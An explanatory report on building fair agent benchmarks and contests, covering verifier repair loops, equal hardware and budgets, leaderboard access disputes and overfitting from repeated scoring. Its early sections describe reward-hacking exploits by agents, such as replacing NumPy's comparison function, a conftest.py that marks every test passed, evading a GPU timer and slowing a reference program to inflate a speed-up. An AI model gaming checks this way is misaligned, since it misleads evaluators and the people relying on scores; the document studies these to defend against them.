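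Taking turns should help, because a repair is new code and can have flaws of its own. In one task, an agent had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. The fixer added protected tests that used a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library. The hacker replaced that function with one that never reports a mismatch. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. Several more rounds followed. Opus 5 later beat the one-off repair of this task in all three attempts, but beat the loop's version in none.

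The gains shrink with each round. Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 63.1% over the next 13. Its unhinted rate barely changed after the fifth round. Two or three rounds are still worthwhile for an organiser who can't run 15.

A repair loop stops when its own hacker runs out of attacks, but other attacks may still work. On a KernelBench task about averaging numbers, the hacker had no working attacks left after five accepted repairs. Opus 5 then found one by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the GPU timer didn't measure it. Human repairers can also miss exploits. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on version 2 and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan afterwards found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, making one attempt per task with the tests hidden and one with them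 visible.

Wang and colleagues also paired BenchJack, their auditing program, with a coding agent that patches each exploit, so that auditing and repair run in a loop. After one round, the original exploits almost never worked. But BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched benchmarks again, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds on those four brought the share below 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is encouraging, but a verifier that rejected all work would also bring the share to zero, so an organiser would also want to know how many honest solutions still passed.

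SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because the agent and the evaluator share an environment in both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines in "conftest.py", a file that the test program pytest loads automatically, are enough to mark every test as passed. A patch can block this file, but the environment is still shared. Wang and colleagues call such flaws design choices that somebody has to undo, rather than bugs to patch.

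Zeng and colleagues' results support this. When they ran their loop without separation, Opus 5's hinted attacks still succeeded in 82.0% of trials at the end, compared with 5.2% for the full loop. Their results also show that Terminal-Bench could be repaired, but not by patching the scoring code while leaving it in the environment it shared with the agent. An organiser who inherits a benchmark with a shared environment should therefore separate the agent from the scorer before starting any rounds of repair. If that is impossible, Wang and colleagues suggest using operating-system permissions to control what the agent can read and write.

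### When a stricter verifier rejects good work

Every repair makes the verifier stricter, so it may also reject valid solutions. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair by replaying only the reference solution instead of using a solver. Along with the real exploits, the fixer silently blocked "load_inline", a PyTorch function that compiles custom code from within Python. The check still passed because the reference solution didn't use that function, but a fast, correct kernel that did would have failed.

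This kind of error can be unfair to some entrants yet barely change the averages. Suppose 2% of entrants use an unusual but valid method, and a repaired verifier always rejects it. Those entrants score zero, but the overall pass rate drops by at most two percentage points. In Zeng and colleagues' main experiment, Opus 5's legitimate solve rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%, a difference of about six trials in 306. That could be chance, or one inventive approach may no longer pass. Their replay collection came largely from weaker models, so it probably covers the obvious methods best.

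Checks on how a program is written are especially risky. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, suggests rejecting programs that contain certain Python features, including "os" and "getattr", and checking for programs that finish within microseconds. These rules are easy to apply and will stop some exploits, but honest programs use those features too, and a very fast program may just be good. Zeng and colleagues instead told their fixer to prefer checks on what a program does, so that methods nobody had sampled could still pass.

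In the sorting contest, an organiser could make stored answers useless by creating new lists after the deadline, which leaves the choice of method open. Banning all access to files would also stop entries from reading stored answers, but it would disqualify a program that sorts very long lists in pieces on disk. If a ban is unavoidable, it belongs in the task description, where every entrant can plan around it.

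Loose verifiers still need tightening. A benchmark's tests can be too lenient and too strict at once. Rajan found exploits for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and also cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark rejected correct solutions. Before starting repairs, it makes sense to collect valid solutions that use as many different methods as possible, ideally from several models and a few people, and to replay all of them after every patch.

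### Secret or published scoring code

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. Hiding this logic can make attacks much less successful. Zeng and colleagues found that, after the full loop, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attacks when it couldn't see the verifier and had no hints, and in 63.1% when it could read the code. Rajan also found that a model could exploit 2 of 62 tasks in version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, and only when it had read the tests.

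A secret can leak, and agents may go looking for it, as they did in the ExploitGym incident. Agents can also work out some exploits without seeing the code. On one KernelBench task, a hacker that had read the verifier noticed that the score was the reference program's running time divided by that of its own program. It slowed the reference down and recorded a speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the code, no agent found this trick, but Zhong and colleagues point out that one could have found it just by thinking about the formula.

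An organiser should let the hacker testing the scorer read everything, including the verifier's code, even if entrants never can. When Zeng and colleagues' hacker couldn't read the verifier, the resulting repairs were much weaker. Opus 5's unhinted attacks succeeded in 25.8% of trials instead of 12.1%, and its verifier-aware attacks succeeded in 91.2%.

Publication lets people outside the contest find mistakes. Rajan could test DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, against its reference solutions, and sent its maintainers a proposed fix for each of the nine exploitable tasks. Zhong and colleagues released their patched verifiers and the exploits they had found, and the official Terminal-Bench repository adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks. Open code also helps entrants show that the verifier wrongly rejected an unusual solution. But publication also helps anyone who wants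 to cheat on an unpatched benchmark.

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In a contest, the hidden test data is the equivalent of the key, and the verifier should ideally stay secure even if contestants can read its code. Most verifiers don't yet meet this standard, since nearly two-thirds of verifier-aware attacks still succeed after 15 rounds of repair. For now, the better compromise is to publish the rules and the list of files to be copied before the contest, keep the scoring code closed while it runs, and release the code afterwards. The organiser can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code at the start, so that anyone can later confirm the code didn't change during the contest.

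## Giving every entrant the same conditions and access

A verifier that marks every entry correctly can still produce an unfair result. Suppose two equally good agents enter the sorting contest, but one works on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and the other on one with four. The first will probably submit a faster program, which will correctly receive more points. The difference in score is still evaluator bias, because it comes from the machines rather than the agents.

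A contest measures different things depending on how the organiser handles each condition that can differ between entrants. The organiser can give everyone the same amount, let the amount vary and publish it beside the score, or reward entrants who use less.

| Condition | Sensible default | What the score then measures | What another choice would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Equalise, with room to spare | Skill at the task on an ordinary machine | A tight limit adds skill at economising |
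| Time | Equalise, generously | Whether the agent can do the task at all | A tight limit or a speed bonus adds quickness |
| Spending on the model | Cap it or report it | Performance at a known price | With neither, the score partly reflects the entrant's wealth |
| Tools and harness | Equalise to compare models; report to compare whole agents | The model in one harness, or the complete product | Mixing the two without labels measures neither |
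| Internet access | Equalise, usually by blocking it | Doing the task unaided | Open access adds skill at finding answers |
| Number of attempts | Equalise | Success within that many tries | Unlimited tries reward persistence and money |
| Interface | Equalise | Skill at the task | A special format adds the developer's effort in adapting to it |

### Hardware and time

The best measurements of hardware effects come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The software that runs containers has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the figure that Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use killed the container. It then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six configurations, ranging from this strict one to no limit. The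 score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict configuration.

Raising resources to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. When resources were raised further, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was now solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others succeed under that limit by writing the mathematics from scratch.

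Putting every entrant on the same machine removes one kind of unfairness, but the size of the machine still favours some habits over others. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only its own models rigorously, though it thinks others behave similarly. It advises organisers to set the kill limit far enough above the guaranteed amount to prevent accidental crashes, but not so far that scores rise by more than chance. It also suggests distrusting leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

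Terminal-Bench used this method to reset the resources for its version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Agents can still use very different amounts of computing under such a generous limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Showing those numbers beside the scores would help anyone choosing between the two.

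### Budgets in money or in tokens

A cap on resource use can favor some agents over others depending on whether it is set in tokens or dollars. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks such as checking invoices and handling insurance appeals. Without any training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 used almost the same number of tokens per task, 776,000 and 786,000, but the average cost was about 4 cents for DeepSeek and $1.37 for Opus. A cap of 800,000 tokens would therefore treat the two about equally, while a cap of $1 would cut Opus off partway through an average task and pay for about 25 attempts by DeepSeek.

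Organizers can cap each entrant's spending or its token use, but neither cap is neutral. A spending cap is better if the contest is meant to help buyers, and a token cap is better for comparing how efficiently agents work, since prices change. Either is better than letting entrants set their own limits, because entrants with different limits don't face the same test. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that the developers of the coding agent SWE-Agent set their own limit of $4 per task.

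Publishing agents' costs instead of capping them works well for a leaderboard. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, lists cost beside score and highlights the agents that no other agent beats on both. This usually highlights several agents, so a contest with a single prize needs a cost cap or a formula that weighs cost against quality.

### Tools, information and attempts

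The harness can matter as much as the hardware. Snorkel AI, a data company, publishes results for Terminal-Bench 2.1. With Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. With their developers' harnesses, Gemini scored 65.8% in Gemini CLI and Claude scored 68.9% in Claude Code. Gemini's lead of nearly 8 points disappeared, though Claude's lead of about 3 points may be due to chance, since the margins of error are between 2.5 and 3 points. A common harness is fair to the models only in that they all use it. A contest between finished products should let each entrant bring its own harness and name that harness in the entry's label, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* does with entries such as "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)".

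Access to information can affect scores even more than hardware does. The GDPevo tasks come in groups of five training tasks and five test tasks, and the test tasks recombine company rules that can be learned from the training tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 49.4% on the test tasks with no training and 55.8% after seeing only the training questions. It scored 57.8% when it also received scores for its own training attempts, and 64.5% when it received the correct answers instead. An entrant with the answers to related tasks could therefore score 15 points higher than an equally good entrant with no training, which is more than twice the largest hardware effect that Anthropic measured.

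Telling agents not to look things up is a poor way to equalise information, because some agents explore more than others. Zhou and colleagues run every attempt in a container that holds only approved files. Blocking the internet would make some tasks, such as finding relevant papers, pointless. For these, AstaBench limits its standard tools to a fixed collection of papers with a cut-off date.

The number of attempts at each task needs a limit too. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time, so scores from one try and from five aren't comparable. Submissions to the contest also need a limit, which a team can get around by splitting up. PokeAgent's *Official Competition Rules*, for a 2025 contest between game-playing agents, allow each team five submissions in 24 hours and one final entry. Teams may merge, but the merged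 team's submissions can't exceed the allowance earned up to that point.

### What a shared protocol equalises

An agent can also lose points because it doesn't fit the test's software. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), evaluation scripts make assumptions about an agent's design that not all agents satisfy. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBeats*, propose solving this by packaging the evaluator as an agent too. This "judge agent" holds the test environment, sends out tasks, collects the results and computes the score, which it can do with ordinary code. It communicates with entrants through two open standards, A2A for handing out tasks and MCP for access to tools.

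The AgentBeats documentation points out that an agent may need ten adaptations to enter ten ordinary benchmarks. The protocol reduces this to one. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), which uses the protocol, describes this saving as the approach's main value and acknowledges that ordinary benchmarks can also handle problems such as timeouts.

The researchers tested the protocol in a five-month open competition. According to Berkeley RDI's *Announcing*, participants first built benchmarks and then agents to excel on them. They produced 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be judged.

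The protocol lets all of these agents connect through the same interface, but their test conditions can still differ because each judge agent's author chooses the tasks, the environment and the measure of success. One author might allow 15 minutes and another eight hours, and both would comply with the protocol. Liu and colleagues also ran a case study on coding agents, and the results agreed with the public record. This suggests that the protocol itself doesn't distort scores much, but a benchmark copied faithfully into it still has the original's flaws.

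Organisers therefore have to add their own rules. Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit*, a security contest built on the same approach, gives each agent $10 of model credit and 15 minutes per task. It forbids changes to the judge agent, and the organisers rerun every submission. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the main competition's judges reward low cost and good results across several benchmarks, and discourage lookup tables written for particular benchmarks. A contest in which participants write the tests also needs a rule for anyone who enters an agent against their own judge agent, and the simplest rule is not to count that score.

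### Keeping the evaluation software fixed

Some organisers now have an AI agent run the evaluation, even when fixed code awards the points. In GDPevo, this agent copies files, starts the containers, matches each tested agent with the notes it made in training, calls the grader, deals with crashes and adds up the results. A weak model in this role could copy the wrong file or fail to restart an interrupted run, and the entrant would lose the points.

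The way an evaluation agent handles crashed runs can noticeably change an entrant's score. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks when its runs don't crash, but 6% of them crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Its expected score is 70% if the evaluation agent restarts crashed runs and about 66% if it counts them as failures. Two equal entrants could therefore end up about 4 points apart if the organiser upgraded the evaluation agent between their runs and the upgrade changed how it handles crashes.

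Zhou and colleagues keep the evaluation agent's model, version, reasoning setting, prompt, tool permissions, retry policy and rules for combining results the same for every agent they compare. They keep the records of failed or contaminated attempts and replace those attempts under the original rules, so that nobody can quietly drop them or score them as zero. This advice comes from their experience of building the benchmark, and they don't quantify the harm from changing the evaluation agent. The evaluation agent was typically Codex with GPT-5.5, which was also one of the four agents under test. It had little opportunity to favour itself because fixed code did the grading, but an outsider might still prefer a different evaluation agent.

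### Unequal access on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about unequal access concerns Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, and now ranks agents as well as chatbots. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

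"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers had tested many unnamed model variants on Chatbot Arena and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. To see how much luck can add when a developer picks the best of several scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

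Access to data was also unequal. Developers can learn from the prompts that their models receive, and OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7%. At their peak, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. The site also stopped showing 205 models without telling their developers, although its official list of retired models had only 47 entries.

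The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard and had suspected that the site was showing one of them too rarely.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. Some of its objections are good:

- The paper simulates the benefit of private testing, and LMArena points out that the size of the benefit depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. The paper's own figures also conflict. It puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.
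- The paper reports that training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. That result was on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge, and it doesn't show the same gain on the live site.

Other objections from LMArena are weaker. It correctly says that the two identical copies' scores didn't really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. But a developer who can publish the higher score still gains from that noise. LMArena also says that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

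The central disagreement is about what equal access means. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Larger companies submit more because they make more models. Every developer has the same permission under this policy, but a laboratory with one model can't use permission to test 27, so only a limit on the number of variants would make the advantage equal.

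The rules have changed several times since. In April 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to please voters. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly. In May 2025 LMArena began to mark scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. Under the newest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough fresh votes arrive. The researchers' five recommendations have fared as follows:

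| Recommendation | Arena's newest rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No. The developer gets the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Show models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
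| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena also reweights the votes so that showing one model more often doesn't bias its rating, but that model's developer still gets more data. In 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, whereas the current rules refer to releasing "a fraction" of the data, so outsiders may find the ranking harder to check than they once expected.

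### When an entrant pays for the evaluator

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The obvious customers are the companies whose models Arena ranks. This gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that its largest customers would dislike, such as a limit on private variants, though it doesn't show that anyone has bought a better rank.

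The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a conflict of interest can damage trust in a result even if nobody cheats. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known this.

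Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the group had been wrong not to be more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems for independent checks. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a stronger harness in its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access. But with so many differences between the tests, outsiders couldn't tell how much of OpenAI's score to believe.

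Benchmarks are expensive, and the companies with the most money to spend on them are often entrants. Terminal-Bench lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI among the funders of its leaderboard runs, and the Anthropic engineer who devised the hardware calibration also ran it for version 4.0. Entrants' help can improve a benchmark, as when Z.ai's work contributed to the repair of 11 of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench (2026) changed in version 2.1. Still, a company has more reason to report a fault that lowers its own model's score than one that raises it. Repairs can also change scores substantially. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1. An organiser who accepts such help should ask all entrants for fault reports and rerun every entrant after a repair.

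Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a result, but they can't know by how much. It is better if no entrant can see the final test tasks or their answers, even if that entrant funded them, and if the funding contract leaves the organiser free to publish any result. An entrant's model should not be the only judge, since model judges can favour models from their own family.

### What to disclose

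*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a minimum package for agent evaluations that includes exact versions of the tasks and environment, full logs and confidence intervals. A competition also has to account for access and money. An organiser should publish:

- the exact versions of the tasks, the scoring code and the software or agent that runs the evaluation, with its retry rule;
- the guaranteed and maximum hardware, the time limit and any cap on tokens or money;
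- the tools, internet access and practice material that each entrant had;
- each entrant's model, settings and harness, and whether the public can use the same version;
- how many variants and attempts each entrant made, including private and withdrawn ones;
- the cost and margin of error of every score;
- every crashed, repeated or excluded run, and every task or entrant removed, with the reason;
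- who funds or owns the evaluator, buys services from it or supplies its judges, and which of them have seen the tasks or answers.

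## Limiting what agents learn from repeated scoring

The top score in a contest usually overstates the winner's true performance, even with a sound verifier, equal machines and no cheating. Each score includes some random error, and a score is more likely to be the highest when that error raises it. The overestimate grows when entrants use each score to decide what to try next.

### Why the best score falls on fresh tasks

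Suppose an evolutionary search produces 100 variants of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and each variant attempts 100 independent tasks. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant can be expected to score about 62.5%. On fresh tasks, the same variant will score 50% on average.

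The effect grows slowly with the number of variants. The best of 10 would score about 58% and the best of 1,000 about 66%. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the best of 100 variants would score about 56%. Variants that share most of their code tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the effect because their scores differ less by chance.

In most contests true skill varies too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If skill is roughly normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the random error has variance σ², the best estimate of an entrant's skill is:

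estimated skill = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

The organiser can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores. Suppose the 100 variants average 50% and their scores have a variance of 50, in squared percentage points. Random error accounts for 25, which leaves 25 for skill, so the fraction is one half. A winner with 68% then has an estimated true pass rate of 59%. In the first example, random error would account for nearly all the variance, and the estimate for every variant would be close to 50%. The formula corrects only for luck. With only a few entrants, the estimate of τ² is too rough to use.

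### Choosing between agents with unequal numbers of tests

Shrinking every score by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking, but shrinkage can change it when some agents have taken more tests than others. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that gives more tests to agents that have done well, which saves money on testing poor ones. Its coding agents edit their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but after every test the search can either create a new agent or test an existing one again.

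An agent that passes its only five tests shouldn't automatically beat one that passes 40 out of 50. The search therefore compares cautious estimates. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, which uses the same search method, give the formula:

BB_ε(a) = Quantile_ε[Beta(1 + S_a, 1 + F_a)]

Here S_a and F_a are the numbers of tests that agent a has passed and failed. The Beta distribution shows how plausible each value of the agent's true pass rate is after those results, if every value was equally plausible beforehand. Iacob and colleagues use the 5th percentile (ε = 0.05) as the estimate, so the true rate has a 95% chance of being higher. The search returns the agent with the highest estimate.

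| Tests passed | Pass rate | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 61% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 64% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 69% |

The ranking by 5th percentile is the reverse of the ranking by pass rate. Ranking by 5th percentile is sensible when the organiser is searching for one reliable agent, but it would be unfair between rival entrants unless they all took the same number of tests. An agent that passes 8 out of 10 tests gets 53%, while one with the same pass rate over 50 tests gets 69%.

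Choosing the variant with the highest 5th percentile for its estimated pass rate doesn't prevent the luckiest of 100 variants from being overrated. When every variant takes 100 tests, the one with the most passes also has the highest 5th percentile, so it is still chosen. If it passed 62 tests, its 5th percentile is about 54%, which is still above its true pass rate of 50%.

### When scores guide the next attempt

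So far the variants have ignored their scores. An entrant that learns from them can fit the test much more closely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this with artificial data. It simulated an analyst who predicts a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables, with 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 held out for checking. The labels were random, so no method could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked best in training. This predictor scored over 63% on the held-out cases. The standard error was half a point, so luck in a single test can't explain the result. The analyst followed a common procedure but used the same held-out cases to choose the variables and to test the predictor.

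*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate attack that exploits repeated scoring. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer among them for each question. With k submissions and n questions, the gain over 50% grows like √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) for keeping only the best set. With 500 submissions and 4,000 questions, a rough calculation gives about 58% for the combined answers and 52.4% for the best single set.

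An agent can do something similar without meaning to. If it tries many small edits and merges those that raised the score, some will have helped only by luck, and their effects on the known tasks can add up.

### What to reveal and how often

The main defences all limit how much an agent can learn about the tasks that decide the result, and each has a cost.

| Defence | Why it helps | Main cost |
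|---|---|---|
| Separate development, selection and hidden test sets | Agents can't fit tasks that never produce feedback | Smaller sets have more random error |
| Score-only feedback | Agents learn less about individual tasks | Honest agents can't see why they failed |
| Submission limits | Entrants have fewer chances of a lucky score | Improvement is slower, and someone must check for duplicate accounts |
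| Fresh tasks | Knowledge of particular old tasks stops helping | Someone must write them and check that they are equally hard |
| Re-scoring a few finalists | The luck that got them into the final no longer counts | It takes extra runs, and a good but unlucky entrant may miss the final |

Iacob and colleagues use all three sets. The agent that edits the code can ask for results on the training tasks, the search chooses agents by their scores on the validation tasks, and the test tasks are used only after the search ends. For an agent that passes half the tasks, dividing 900 tasks equally into three sets raises the standard error of the final score from about 1.7 points to 2.9. The larger error is usually worth accepting, because a more precise score is of little use if the agents have overfitted to the test.

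Score-only feedback makes it harder for agents to search for better solutions. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends detailed scores and partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. A good compromise is to give full details on the development tasks, one overall score on the selection tasks and nothing on the hidden ones. Rounding scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, was rounding much more finely, to five decimal places.

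Re-scoring finalists is often the defence that requires the least extra testing. In the example with 100 variants, the organiser could give the top five 400 fresh tasks each, adding 2,000 runs to the original 10,000. Choosing the highest of the five new scores still inflates the winner's score slightly, by about 3 points on average if all five are equally good. To publish an accurate score for the winner, the organiser should test it again on tasks that were not used to choose it.

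### The Ladder mechanism

Organisers often want a public leaderboard while the contest is running. Blum and Hardt's Ladder keeps one going but releases a new score only when an entrant has clearly improved. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and has a step size η:

1. Start without a published best, which the algorithm treats as an infinite error rate.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden cases.
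3. If that rate is more than η below the published best, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

For k submissions and n test cases, and with a suitable η, the published best is very likely to stay within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the best submission so far. More exactly, for any ε, the probability that it is wrong by more than ε + η after t submissions is at most:

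exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1)

The proof works because an error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. That limits the number of feedback histories an entrant could receive, and so the number of submissions it could make in response. A standard inequality then shows that n cases are probably enough to measure all these possible submissions accurately.

This is a strong result in theory, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 cases, even the best choice of η guarantees accuracy only to within about 22 percentage points, with 95% probability. Accuracy to within 5 points would take roughly 350,000 cases, whereas many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4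 with a randomised version. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k/n) in the worst case.

The Ladder performed much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size. It compares each submission with the previous best on every test case, and releases the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Under their attack on 4,000 labels, its scores showed only a small bias, while those of an ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Because that contest had little overfitting (fitting the test cases instead of the underlying task), the rerun shows that the Ladder did little harm but doesn't show that the contest needed it.

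*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder allows severe overfitting when there are few test cases. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also hides small improvements from honest entrants. If two agents get different results on 20 out of 100 tasks, one standard error is about 4.5 points, so an agent that improves by 3 points sees no change in its reported score. This would be a bigger problem for an evolutionary search, which often needs to compare programs that are below the current best.

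### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, called Thresholdout, lets an analyst check ideas against the same held-out data many times. The analyst has full access to a training set, which in a contest would be the development tasks. For each idea, the software compares the average score on the two sets:

1. If they differ by less than a threshold (with some random noise added), it returns the training score.
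2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, an agent that scores 71% on the development tasks and 69% on the held-out ones will usually be told 71%, so it learns only that its development score is about right. If it instead scores 58% on the held-out tasks, it will usually get a figure near 58%, a sign that it has overfitted. The noise keeps any single held-out case from influencing the answers much.

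The number of held-out cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. The method can answer very many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the predictor's accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good predictor.

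Those experiments used 10,000 held-out cases and settings less strict than the proof requires. At $1 per agent run, answering each question with that many tasks would cost $10,000. The two sets of tasks must also be alike, or the software will treat a difference in difficulty as overfitting. Most agent contests would do better with a small selection set and a hidden set that they use once.

### Does Kaggle's record apply to agents?

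People seem to overfit less than the theory allows. During a Kaggle competition, teams see their scores on one part of the test set (public scores), but scores on another part (private scores) decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two in 120 competitions, looking most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Public and private scores followed each other closely in all but one of the 34, and that one had divided its data unevenly.

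The top 10% of submissions overfit somewhat more, but the effect was usually under 1 percentage point. Larger gaps appeared in a contest with only 90 public test cases and in another with data from just seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for such results. People who use the leaderboard only to see whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

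This is reassuring for automated contests with large tests, but not for most of today's agent contests. In the four largest competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined, the public test sets had between 3,171 and about 530,000 cases. The one with 3,171 cases received 24,263 submissions. If those submissions had been independent and all had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest score would have been about 3.6 points too high by luck. With only 100 tasks, it would have been about 20 points too high. The contest with 90 public cases is therefore closer to a typical agent benchmark than the large ones. An automated search can also run day and night and keep building on whatever scored highest, whereas a person may distrust a change that has no good reason to work.

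### A contest that reports the best of 16 scores

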